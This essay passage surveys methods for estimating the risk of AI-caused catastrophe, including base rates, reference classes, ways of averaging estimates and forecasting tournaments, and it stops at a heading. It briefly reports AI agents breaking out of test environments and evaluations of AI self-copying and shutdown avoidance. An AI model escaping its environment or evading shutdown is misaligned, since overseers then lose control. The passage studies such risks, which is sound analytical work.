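The anthropic shadow can lead observers to underestimate a danger only if three conditions hold. First, the catastrophe must leave few or no observers. Second, there must be no other good evidence of how often it happens. Craters on the Moon record impacts whether or not anybody on Earth survived them, but nothing comparable exists for nuclear wars. Third, observers must not treat their own existence as evidence about the danger, a premise that critics reject.

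The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner in front of a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner should learn something from being alive, even though he could never have observed his own death, because his survival is far more probable if the marksmen meant to miss. Likewise, humanity's survival is more probable if the risk was low. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that the shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk in the way its proponents claim.

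Lukas Finnveden gave an example in the comments on Buck's post. Suppose that people are either good or bad at handling a dangerous technology, and that we initially consider the two equally likely. If they are good at it, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If they are bad at it, those chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. Suppose we then observe that everyone has survived.

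Ordinary Bayesian reasoning favours "good" by 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. The self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, gives the same result. The anthropic shadow needs something like the rival self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who would exist if a hypothesis were true. Finnveden assumed that many parallel worlds exist and counted only people alive today. Nearly all of those people live in worlds where everyone survived, whether people are good at handling the technology (70 out of 71) or bad at it (10 out of 11). The observation therefore hardly distinguishes the two hypotheses, and the probability of "good" is only 52%.

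Finnveden pointed out that this depends heavily on who counts as an observer. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom roughly 8 billion are alive. If all of them count, the self-sampling assumption gives about 87%, almost the same as ordinary reasoning. The earlier people exist under both hypotheses, so finding yourself among the living is then evidence for the safer one. Jessica Taylor argued in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) that the self-sampling assumption does not support the anthropic shadow either.

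### A nuclear war would have left witnesses

Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument has to consider how many people a nuclear war would have left alive. Rafael Harth, commenting on Buck Shlegeris's post, suspected that nuclear war had happened in most branches of the multiverse and that we don't see those branches because they contain far fewer observers. Shlegeris replied that such a war could well have left people alive, so he still had to count its absence as some evidence for the optimists. Shah similarly replied to Vaniver that no man-made disaster has killed even 10% of humanity, and that one of that size would leave 90% of the possible observers.

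The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we accept the version of the self-sampling assumption most favourable to the shadow, counting only people alive now. The 80 close calls then favour a risk of 1% over one of 10% by these ratios:

| Share of people left after a nuclear war | Likelihood ratio for 1% |
|---|---|
| Everyone (no selection effect) | 2,000 |
| Half | 1,400 |
| One in ten | 410 |
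| One in a hundred | 46 |
| Nobody | 1 |

The anthropic shadow cancels the evidence from survival only if the catastrophe would have left nobody alive. If a war would have spared one person in ten, survival is still strong evidence that the close calls were not very close. Doubts about whether the close calls were independent, and about how many there were, matter far more, since either can reduce the ratio to 2 or 3. Finnveden recalled a podcast in which Sandberg himself said that selection effects changed the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two.

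Defenders of the anthropic shadow have tried to extend it to wars with many survivors. One commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* suggested that a nuclear war would leave fewer universities and less of an internet, so fewer people would be asking this question. Daniel Kokotajlo, also commenting on Buck's post, wondered whether future civilisations might simulate our era but rarely simulate ruined worlds. If so, most people would find themselves in worlds without a nuclear war even if such wars were common. But he tentatively concluded that we should act as though nuclear war were unlikely. His reasons were that what simulated people do matters little, and that most unsimulated people who see no nuclear war in their past live in worlds where one is unlikely.

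*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* links Harth's idea to an old argument for the existence of God. Some people infer a designer from the fact that the laws of physics seem finely tuned for life. A common objection is that if there are many universes, some were bound to suit life. The paper argues that if this objection works, the existence of many worlds would equally undermine the inference that nuclear catastrophe is unlikely because none has happened. But the philosopher Roger White disputed the objection in 2000, arguing that the existence of other universes does not make it any more likely that *this* one would permit life. By the same reasoning, other worlds that had a nuclear war would not help explain why ours did not.

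Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are evidence about how often such wars start, but not about how they would end. If one nuclear war in fifty led to an existential catastrophe, the 1.2% annual chance of war from the rule of succession would mean about a 0.02% annual chance of such a catastrophe. No period without war could test the one-in-fifty figure, however. One comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, since a war might, for example, wreck international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons.

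### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The record is much longer for natural dangers. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, because at that rate the chance of surviving so long would be less than one in a million. They concluded that it is probably also below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century, because the chance would then be only 10%. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a limit ten times lower.

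They judged that the anthropic shadow was unlikely to affect these limits much, partly because people have been around to look back for the whole period. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, half of all species like ours would die out within about 10,000 years, and most of their members would look back on a much shorter record than we do.

The limit applies only to dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall warned that it offers no such guarantee about risks from new technology. Even some natural dangers have changed, since a new disease can now spread across the world by plane, though modern medicine is also available. Applying their 10% test to nuclear war, with 81 years instead of 200,000, rules out only an annual risk above about 2.8%. That limit is more than 2,000 times as high as the one for natural extinction, although nuclear war is less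 severe than extinction. Humanity has spent no years alongside AI systems that could overpower it, so the same method gives no limit below 100% for the risk from them.

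## Base rates for a catastrophe caused by AI

There is no record of how often humanity survives advanced AI, so some researchers start from other kinds of events. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and use the frequency of the outcome in that class, called the base rate, as a starting probability. Skilled forecasters often begin this way because a detailed story about the future can seem likely even when events like it are rare.

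To estimate a risk from base rates, a researcher picks a reference class, then counts the events and the opportunities for an event, such as years or inventions. Dividing the first count by the second gives a rate, which she converts to the period she cares about. If the rate is a constant r per year, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. She then adjusts the result for differences between the new case and the past ones.

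### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, went through these steps for large losses of human life. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics.

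Steinhardt puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year. He got this from a curve he fitted to the data, on which an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as common. At that rate we would expect only about one such event since 1500, so the record is too short to test that part of the curve.

Over 75 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe of the larger kind is

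1 − 0.998⁷⁵ = 14%

and the chance of at least one that kills 1% is 78%.

Neither figure is a rate of extinction, because an event that killed 10% of humanity today would leave more than seven billion people alive. The curve must fall below its trend somewhere before it reaches events that kill everyone, at least for the dangers our ancestors faced. Extending the trend that far gives a risk of 0.02% a year, or 1.5% over 75 years, and at that rate our species would have had less than one chance in a hundred million billion of lasting 200,000 years. We would also expect the curve to fall because people fighting a war usually want their own side to survive, and a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of people to infect. Turning the 14% into a risk of extinction would require a separate estimate of how often such an event goes on to kill everybody else.

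Even the 2% depends on which period is counted. Steinhardt's full list has 17 events of that size, six of them before 1500. Those six were spread over at least fifteen centuries, a rate of 0.4% a year or less. He attributed the difference to missing records, which is plausible, but someone who trusted the older records would start from a much lower figure.

The last event of this size was in 1961 at the latest. COVID-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million people, well under 1% of the world's population. The long gap might mean that the world has become safer, but if the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be a 27% chance of going 65 years without one.

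Years may also be the wrong measure of exposure. Steinhardt noted that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If the number of catastrophes depends on economic growth rather than elapsed time, we should expect far more of them per decade now, though he did not think the data fit this pattern.

Steinhardt's base rate gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and he expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. Two thirds of the resulting 15% therefore comes from his judgement about AI rather than from the historical record.

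### One event belongs to many classes

Steinhardt used a class of events that killed many people. If he had used new technologies instead, the rate would have been zero, since by his count no technology has directly caused a catastrophe of this size. This is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because any event belongs to many classes with different rates.

The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. He imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics can be correct, but they give opposite answers about whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here would be Englishmen with consumption in Madeira.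 For AI, the narrowest class is superhuman AI systems. That class is empty, so any base rate has to come from a wider class, whose members differ from AI in ways that might matter.

Using a wider reference class can produce a badly wrong estimate, as one parody shows. A reader was responding to an estimate that used past war deaths to judge whether a war could cause extinction, and proposed judging AI the same way, by deaths caused by machines. Traffic accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 0.015% of humanity, and factory accidents kill fewer, so a machine disaster would have to be thousands of times worse than a typical year to kill everyone. The reader's mock conclusion was that AI, being a machine, is nothing to worry about.

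The numbers are fine, but their only connection to the conclusion is that cars and AI are both called machines. Car crashes are mostly independent of one another, and a car that kills its driver does not then try to kill others. People who worry about AI imagine systems that pursue a goal, copy themselves and resist attempts to stop them. Road deaths can't be used to estimate how often such systems would succeed.

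A reference class can mislead even when it contains the right kind of event. Asteroids have killed very few people, if any, in the past 200 years, and extrapolating from those deaths would suggest that an asteroid could hardly kill a billion people. But much larger asteroids hit the Earth before then, including the one that helped wipe out the dinosaurs. Astronomers can estimate the risk better from the sizes and orbits of asteroids, because they understand what produces an impact.

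Steinhardt also tried to choose historical comparisons by their causes. He looked at what had caused past catastrophes and extinctions, and found mostly large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people. He argued that AI resembles the last two, because it can copy itself and developers could train many copies to work together. Most technologies have neither property, so their safety record is weaker evidence that AI will be safe than it seems.

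This is a better basis for classifying AI than the word "machine", but it still requires judgement. Computer worms copy themselves too, and none has killed a noticeable share of humanity. Steinhardt could answer that worms don't adapt or plan, but adding such conditions would leave little in the class besides pathogens, predators and people, which differ from AI in other ways.

### Freitas-Groff's six classes

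Instead of defending a single class, a researcher can collect several and see how much they disagree. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), did this for superhuman artificial general intelligence. He estimated two things: the chance that it causes human extinction, and the share of the resources now available to people that it will control. For the fifty years after its arrival, his figures were:

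| Class | Extinction, range | Extinction, average | Control, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | n/a |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | n/a |
| Governments and companies | n/a | n/a | 20% |

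Freitas-Groff weighted the averages, counting estimates less if he found them redundant or implausible. He trusted the class of intelligent species most, followed by the known threats.

**More intelligent species.** People who worry about AI often say it could do to us what we did to other animals. Freitas-Groff found that about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, as did 67% of genera, the larger groups to which species belong. He knew of no other intelligent species that had caused extinctions, so he also divided the human figures by the number of species in our wider family. Dividing 50% by the eight species of great ape gives about 6%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. He also included invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place but aren't necessarily intelligent. Each mammal predator that people introduced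 to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

The divisor matters most here, and it is hard to justify either dividing or not dividing. Superhuman AI would surely have more in common with the first species to build cities than with a randomly chosen monkey, which is a reason not to divide. On the other hand, Freitas-Groff cites Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. If greater intelligence usually makes so little difference to other species, humans may be a special case.

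The animals' fate also depended on how suddenly humans appeared. Freitas-Groff reports that 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived from elsewhere, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Steinhardt explains that animals in Africa and Eurasia evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, which gave them time to develop defences. This fits Shah's view that a gradual takeoff would be safer than a sudden one. But the animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, while people might have only a few years even in a gradual takeoff.

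**Known extinction threats.** This class contains other things that people have said could kill everyone, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff included only threats with probability estimates based on data or physics rather than personal guesses. The highest estimate was for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.06% over fifty years. The lowest nonzero estimate was for the collapse of empty space, at 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰ a year.

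The argument for using this class is that superhuman AI is also, so far, only something that people say could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff expected the class's rates to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is very difficult and a system trying to do it would be more likely to succeed.

**Earlier inventions.** Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that somebody at the time might reasonably have feared would end the world. None did. He then used the Jeffreys prior, the starting assumption that halved the estimate for nuclear war in the previous section. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a probability of

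1 ÷ (2n + 2)

His fifty-year estimates of about 6%, 5% and 0.6% correspond to about 7, 9 and 81 past inventions, respectively. The count depends on how he defined a threatening invention and whether he grouped similar ones together. All three estimates use the same history, in which humanity did not go extinct, but dividing it into more inventions lowers the estimated risk about tenfold.

Freitas-Groff thought these figures should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because the calculation starts by giving the first invention a 50% chance of causing extinction and ignores everything else we know about human survival. He also worked out how high the risk could be before humanity's survival would be surprising, and found that if each of nine inventions carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving them all.

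**AI systems so far.** A public database lists incidents in which AI systems caused harm. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the number of people killed and extended them to eight billion deaths. Most curves gave a probability of zero, and those with the heaviest tails gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None passed a statistical test of fit, and he told readers to be very sceptical of the results.

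Another weakness of this class is that the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations would barely affect the estimate, because they would add incidents to such a database but apparently no deaths. Yet an AI agent breaking out of its test environment is much better evidence about losing control of AI than a fatal crash in a self-driving car is.

**Defective products.** If a dangerous AI system is a faulty product, the rate of serious faults in other products might be relevant. Within fifty years of production, manufacturers recall 59% of car models for some defect and 8% for a defect that could kill someone. Companies withdraw about 1.4% of new drugs because of safety problems. Freitas-Groff put the chance of dying from a safety fault in meat at about 1 in 5 billion, by multiplying the share of meat recalled by an assumed one-in-a-million risk of death from recalled meat. The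 highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of nearly three billion because they measure different things, and it is unclear which corresponds to extinction.

Some people regard large organisations, such as governments and companies, as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds. Freitas-Groff used them only to estimate control. For example, American governments spend an amount equal to about 44% of the country's output, and companies own more than half of the world's assets. He admitted that it is hard to separate what an organisation controls from what its members control.

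Combining the classes, Freitas-Groff estimated a prior of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and of between 5% and 60% for AI control over current human resources. His averages were about 0.03% to 4% for extinction and 16% to 26% for control.

The two averages for extinction come from the same estimates. The 4% is an ordinary weighted average, in which a few high estimates count for a lot. The 0.03% is a geometric average, which very low estimates pull down. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric average is 0.1%. Two people who accept all the same classes and weights could therefore reach probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on which average they use.

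Freitas-Groff called his work rough, and some of the figures are inconsistent. The average for AI's share of the economy, 31%, is below the lowest estimate in its class, 34%. The 0.1% maximum for existing AI systems appears to cover ten years instead of fifty, and should be about 0.5%. These errors are small compared with the differences between classes.

He concluded that single-digit or low double-digit percentages are consistent with history, and that a much higher probability of extinction requires a very particular choice of reference class. Only the effect of humans on megafauna produced such a figure. The study is therefore more useful for showing what a pessimist or an optimist must assume than for deciding which of them is right.

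### Why control comes out higher than extinction

Freitas-Groff was surprised that AI taking control came out so much more likely than extinction, but the reference classes explain the difference, because takeovers have been more common in history than total extinctions. Humans have taken over about half of the world's land, yet most species are still alive. Governments and companies have acquired enormous resources without wiping out the people they took them from. Inventions have transformed the world several times without ending it.

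The two numbers also measure different things. The extinction number is the probability of an event, while the control number is an expected share. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything, which might describe an ordinary modern economy. It could also mean that there is a 20% chance AI will control everything, which could be a catastrophe, and an 80% chance it will control nothing.

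Control by AI also doesn't have to be bad for people. Part of the takeover estimate comes from forecasts of how much work machines could automate, and a company whose software does most of its work may still be doing what its owners want. Freitas-Groff therefore treated takeover as broader than existential catastrophe. He treated extinction as narrower, since humanity could survive but permanently lose its power. He thought the risk of existential catastrophe should lie between his estimates for extinction and takeover. Those estimates are far apart, and where the risk falls between them depends mostly on whether AI systems will do what people want, which none of his reference classes measures directly.

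In Critch's story of the automated companies, machines take over production long before anyone dies. Under a base rate for control, the world would count as taken over at that early stage, when nobody could yet tell whether it was heading for a disaster.

### Christiano's prior

Paul Christiano started from the value of the future instead of counting cases. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which took place in August 2019, he said that most things can't reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many things could, there would be hardly any value left. With 100 such problems, each removing a tenth of what remained, the future would keep

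0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.00003

of its value, or about 1 part in 38,000. So before hearing any particular argument about AI, he thought we should doubt that it is one of the few problems this serious. He added that people building an AI system would presumably try to make it do what they want.

Starting from this prior, he considered the arguments and guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he said he had made the number up. He thought a real alignment problem was about twice as likely to exist as not, but that things might still turn out well. Ordinary effort might be enough to solve the problem, researchers might find a theoretical solution in advance, or people might decide not to build the dangerous systems.

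Rohin Shah summarised the interview in his newsletter and repeated the argument that few problems can be this bad. Others found a gap in the argument, so he later added a note pointing readers to a comment. The argument assumes that the future has a lot of expected value to begin with, and one reader asked why anyone should assume that when the future might be bleak.

A reply in the same discussion tried to defend the argument. Suppose some possible worlds are "fragile", with 100 problems that each cut their remaining value by 10%, and others are "robust", with no such problems. A robust world is then worth tens of thousands of times as much as a fragile one, so nearly all the expected value of the future is in robust worlds unless robust worlds are extremely unlikely.

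That is correct, but it concerns where the value lies, and the prior was supposed to estimate probability. If half of all worlds are fragile, there is a 50% chance that ours is, however little value the fragile ones contain. A commenter compared this to falling from a 90-storey building. You will almost certainly hit the ground, even though most of the value in your future lies in the unlikely case where somebody has put up a net.

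The corrected argument may still affect what people should do. If nothing can save a fragile world, people should act as though they live in a more robust one. But another commenter pointed out that effort is equally wasted in a world so robust that it will be fine anyway. Decisions depend on where effort makes a difference, which could easily be in a world with one serious problem that people may or may not take seriously. None of this supports a low starting probability for a catastrophe caused by AI, though readers of the original summary would naturally have thought the argument did.

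### The case that no class will do

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for policy. They accept that no reference class is perfect, and place predictions on a spectrum. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. Insurers who use different records of car accidents might get answers that differ by 20%, which is good enough for them. Political events are harder to predict. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, Philip Tetlock noted that they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

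They put extinction from AI far beyond all of these. They argue that animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Scientists can work out how often large asteroids hit by observing thousands of small impacts and applying physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and its governance will develop.

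Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting other things doesn't show that someone can estimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate very small risks a thousandfold without damaging her record.

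They believe a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a number without a sound method behind it doesn't provide one. They don't object to such estimates as an academic activity, and they agree that history can offer qualitative lessons.

Freitas-Groff had already answered part of this in his study. Critics use the term "reference-class tennis" for arguments in which each side picks the class that suits it and nobody wins. He replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of results helps to show which probabilities are reasonable. He also recommended using a base rate to start a discussion, not to end one. This is persuasive against someone who thinks history supports only a tiny risk or only an enormous one. It is less persuasive against Narayanan and Kapoor, because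 a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is roughly what they would expect from a method that doesn't work.

A reader of their essay objected instead that the uncertainty also undermines their own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so they favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader wondered why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

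Accepting or rejecting a safety rule implies a judgment about the risk, even if nobody states a number. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction extends well to either side of 0.2%, however, so his base rates alone are not enough to decide whether to adopt the rule.

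Another reader raised a problem with any estimate of this kind. To decide whether to act, a government needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. This is clear for asteroids, which arrive whether or not we prepare. But companies try to make their AI systems controllable in order to sell them, so there is no obvious line between ordinary development and efforts to reduce the risk. Shah estimated a 90% chance of safety without help from longtermists, but somebody who drew the line elsewhere could give a different figure without otherwise disagreeing with him.

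Narayanan and Kapoor have since relied on a reference class themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, because people and institutions take a long time to change how they work. They could reasonably say that forecasting the speed of this change is different from forecasting a catastrophe, since many technologies have spread through economies and none has escaped human control. But if AI spreads slowly, people will have longer to notice and respond to its dangers, so their reference class for the speed of change also affects estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

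## How priors are combined and how far arguments should move them

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The method used to combine such estimates into a single prior can matter as much as any later evidence.

The ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 is 8.3%. A common alternative is to turn both probabilities into odds and take their geometric mean, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

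√(1/9,999 × 1/5) = 1/224

Odds of 1 to 224 are a probability of about 0.45%. Someone who starts at 8.3% needs evidence that favours extinction by 11 to 1 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 0.45% needs evidence that favours it by 224 to 1.

### When each average makes sense

As with rival models of coordination, the ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the estimates is right but has no idea which. If a coin toss decided whether she lived in a world with a risk of 1 in 6 or one with almost none, her risk would be about 1 in 12.

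The geometric mean works well for combining several estimates of the same quantity, each with its own error. People who misjudge a small probability are often wrong by some factor, such as ten, and in a geometric mean a tenfold overestimate cancels a tenfold underestimate. If the true risk is 1% and two people estimate 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean of their odds is about 1%.

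The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether people combine their estimates before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose two people start at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, then both see evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. They move to 0.11% and 69%, and the geometric mean is 4.7% in either order. The ordinary average is 50% if they combine first and 34% if they combine afterwards. A defender of the ordinary average can reply that the evidence should also change the weights. The evidence was nearly three times as probable on the 1-in-6 view, so that view should now get a weight of 73%, which brings the average back to 50%.

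Both methods are sensitive to extreme answers, as Freitas-Groff's two averages showed. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, reports that AI experts surveyed about extinction in the next five years gave figures from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The ordinary average of those two extremes is 5%, and the geometric mean is about one in a million.

The main doubt in applying Freitas-Groff's base rates is which class AI belongs to, and that favours taking their ordinary average, which is 8.3%. But almost all of that figure comes from the 1-in-6 estimate. If that estimate should get a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the average falls to 1.7%, so the weight is more worth debating than the formula.

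### Counting the same history twice

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no method of averaging can remove an error that everyone shares. titotal describes how such errors could spread. A prominent thinker guesses 5%, and a few colleagues keep the number in mind when they make their own estimates. Soon 5% is the moderate position, even though the people repeating it have supplied only one estimate between them.

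One person can make the same mistake alone, by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she gives equal weight to an optimistic model of coordination, which implies a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a pessimistic one, which implies 40%. Her estimate is 21%. She thinks that eighty years without a nuclear war are three times as probable under the optimistic model, so its weight rises to 75% and her estimate falls to 11.5%. She then reflects that humanity has survived its most dangerous inventions, nuclear weapons above all, and divides the odds of catastrophe by three again, which lowers her estimate to 4.2%.

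But if the nuclear record is relevant to AI only because it shows how well people coordinate, she has counted it twice, and her odds against catastrophe are 23 to 1 when they should be about 8 to 1.

The size of the error depends on how much of the base rate comes from the shared case. Suppose nuclear weapons are one of the nine inventions behind a base rate of 5%. Removing them would raise it only to 5.6%, so counting them twice would do little harm. But if she had used all nine inventions to judge how well people coordinate, she would be counting all the evidence behind the base rate twice.

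Pessimists can count the same evidence twice too. The extinction of large animals after humans arrived is one of Freitas-Groff's reference classes, and it is also often used to illustrate the argument that a more intelligent species pushes aside a less intelligent one. Someone who bases her prior on these extinctions and then raises it because of that argument has counted them twice. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* advises against tallying arguments for this reason, since they usually share many assumptions.

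### The tournament

Debate might bring people's estimates closer together even if they start from different priors. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part in four stages. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

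These were the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

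The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if they were seeking confirmation of their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

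Bayes' rule does not guarantee agreement, however, since shared evidence leaves the ratio between two people's odds unchanged. Opinions are evidence too, so it is surprising that the participants learned so little from one another's, unless each group thought the other's judgement was poor.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Some participants blamed the format, because they argued through comment threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply.

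The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but the survey did not include them.

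### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

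The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, and only one cited a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

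The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. This excludes a future in which AI takes control and billions of people live on. But the definition does not explain most of the gap between the two groups' estimates. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics said 1% and the worried group said 32%.

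### How much of the gap came from priors

The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory.

Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the effect on a typical pair, whom they called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities, Blake's estimate will hardly change and Yael's will rise to 30.5%, widening the gap between them. If evaluators do not find them, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4% and the gap will shrink. Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of the discovery at 22%, using the geometric mean of the pair's odds. On average, learning whether evaluators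 find the abilities should close only about 5% of the gap.

The study did not measure what share priors explain, so it would be a mistake to attribute the other 95% to them. The 5% is the expected effect of one question, and many other things will happen by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would settle it, because if they could, they would probably disagree less already.

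Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median date by which participants expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over that period, the chance by 2100 would be less than 3%.

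Sceptics also tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants tended to start from the large animals that died out when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about reference classes, specifically whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

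They also disagreed about what new evidence would mean. Ten participants thought that very fast economic growth by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. If three of five named alignment researchers, including Shah and Christiano, said by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would keep theirs the same.

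### How the shorter forecasts turned out

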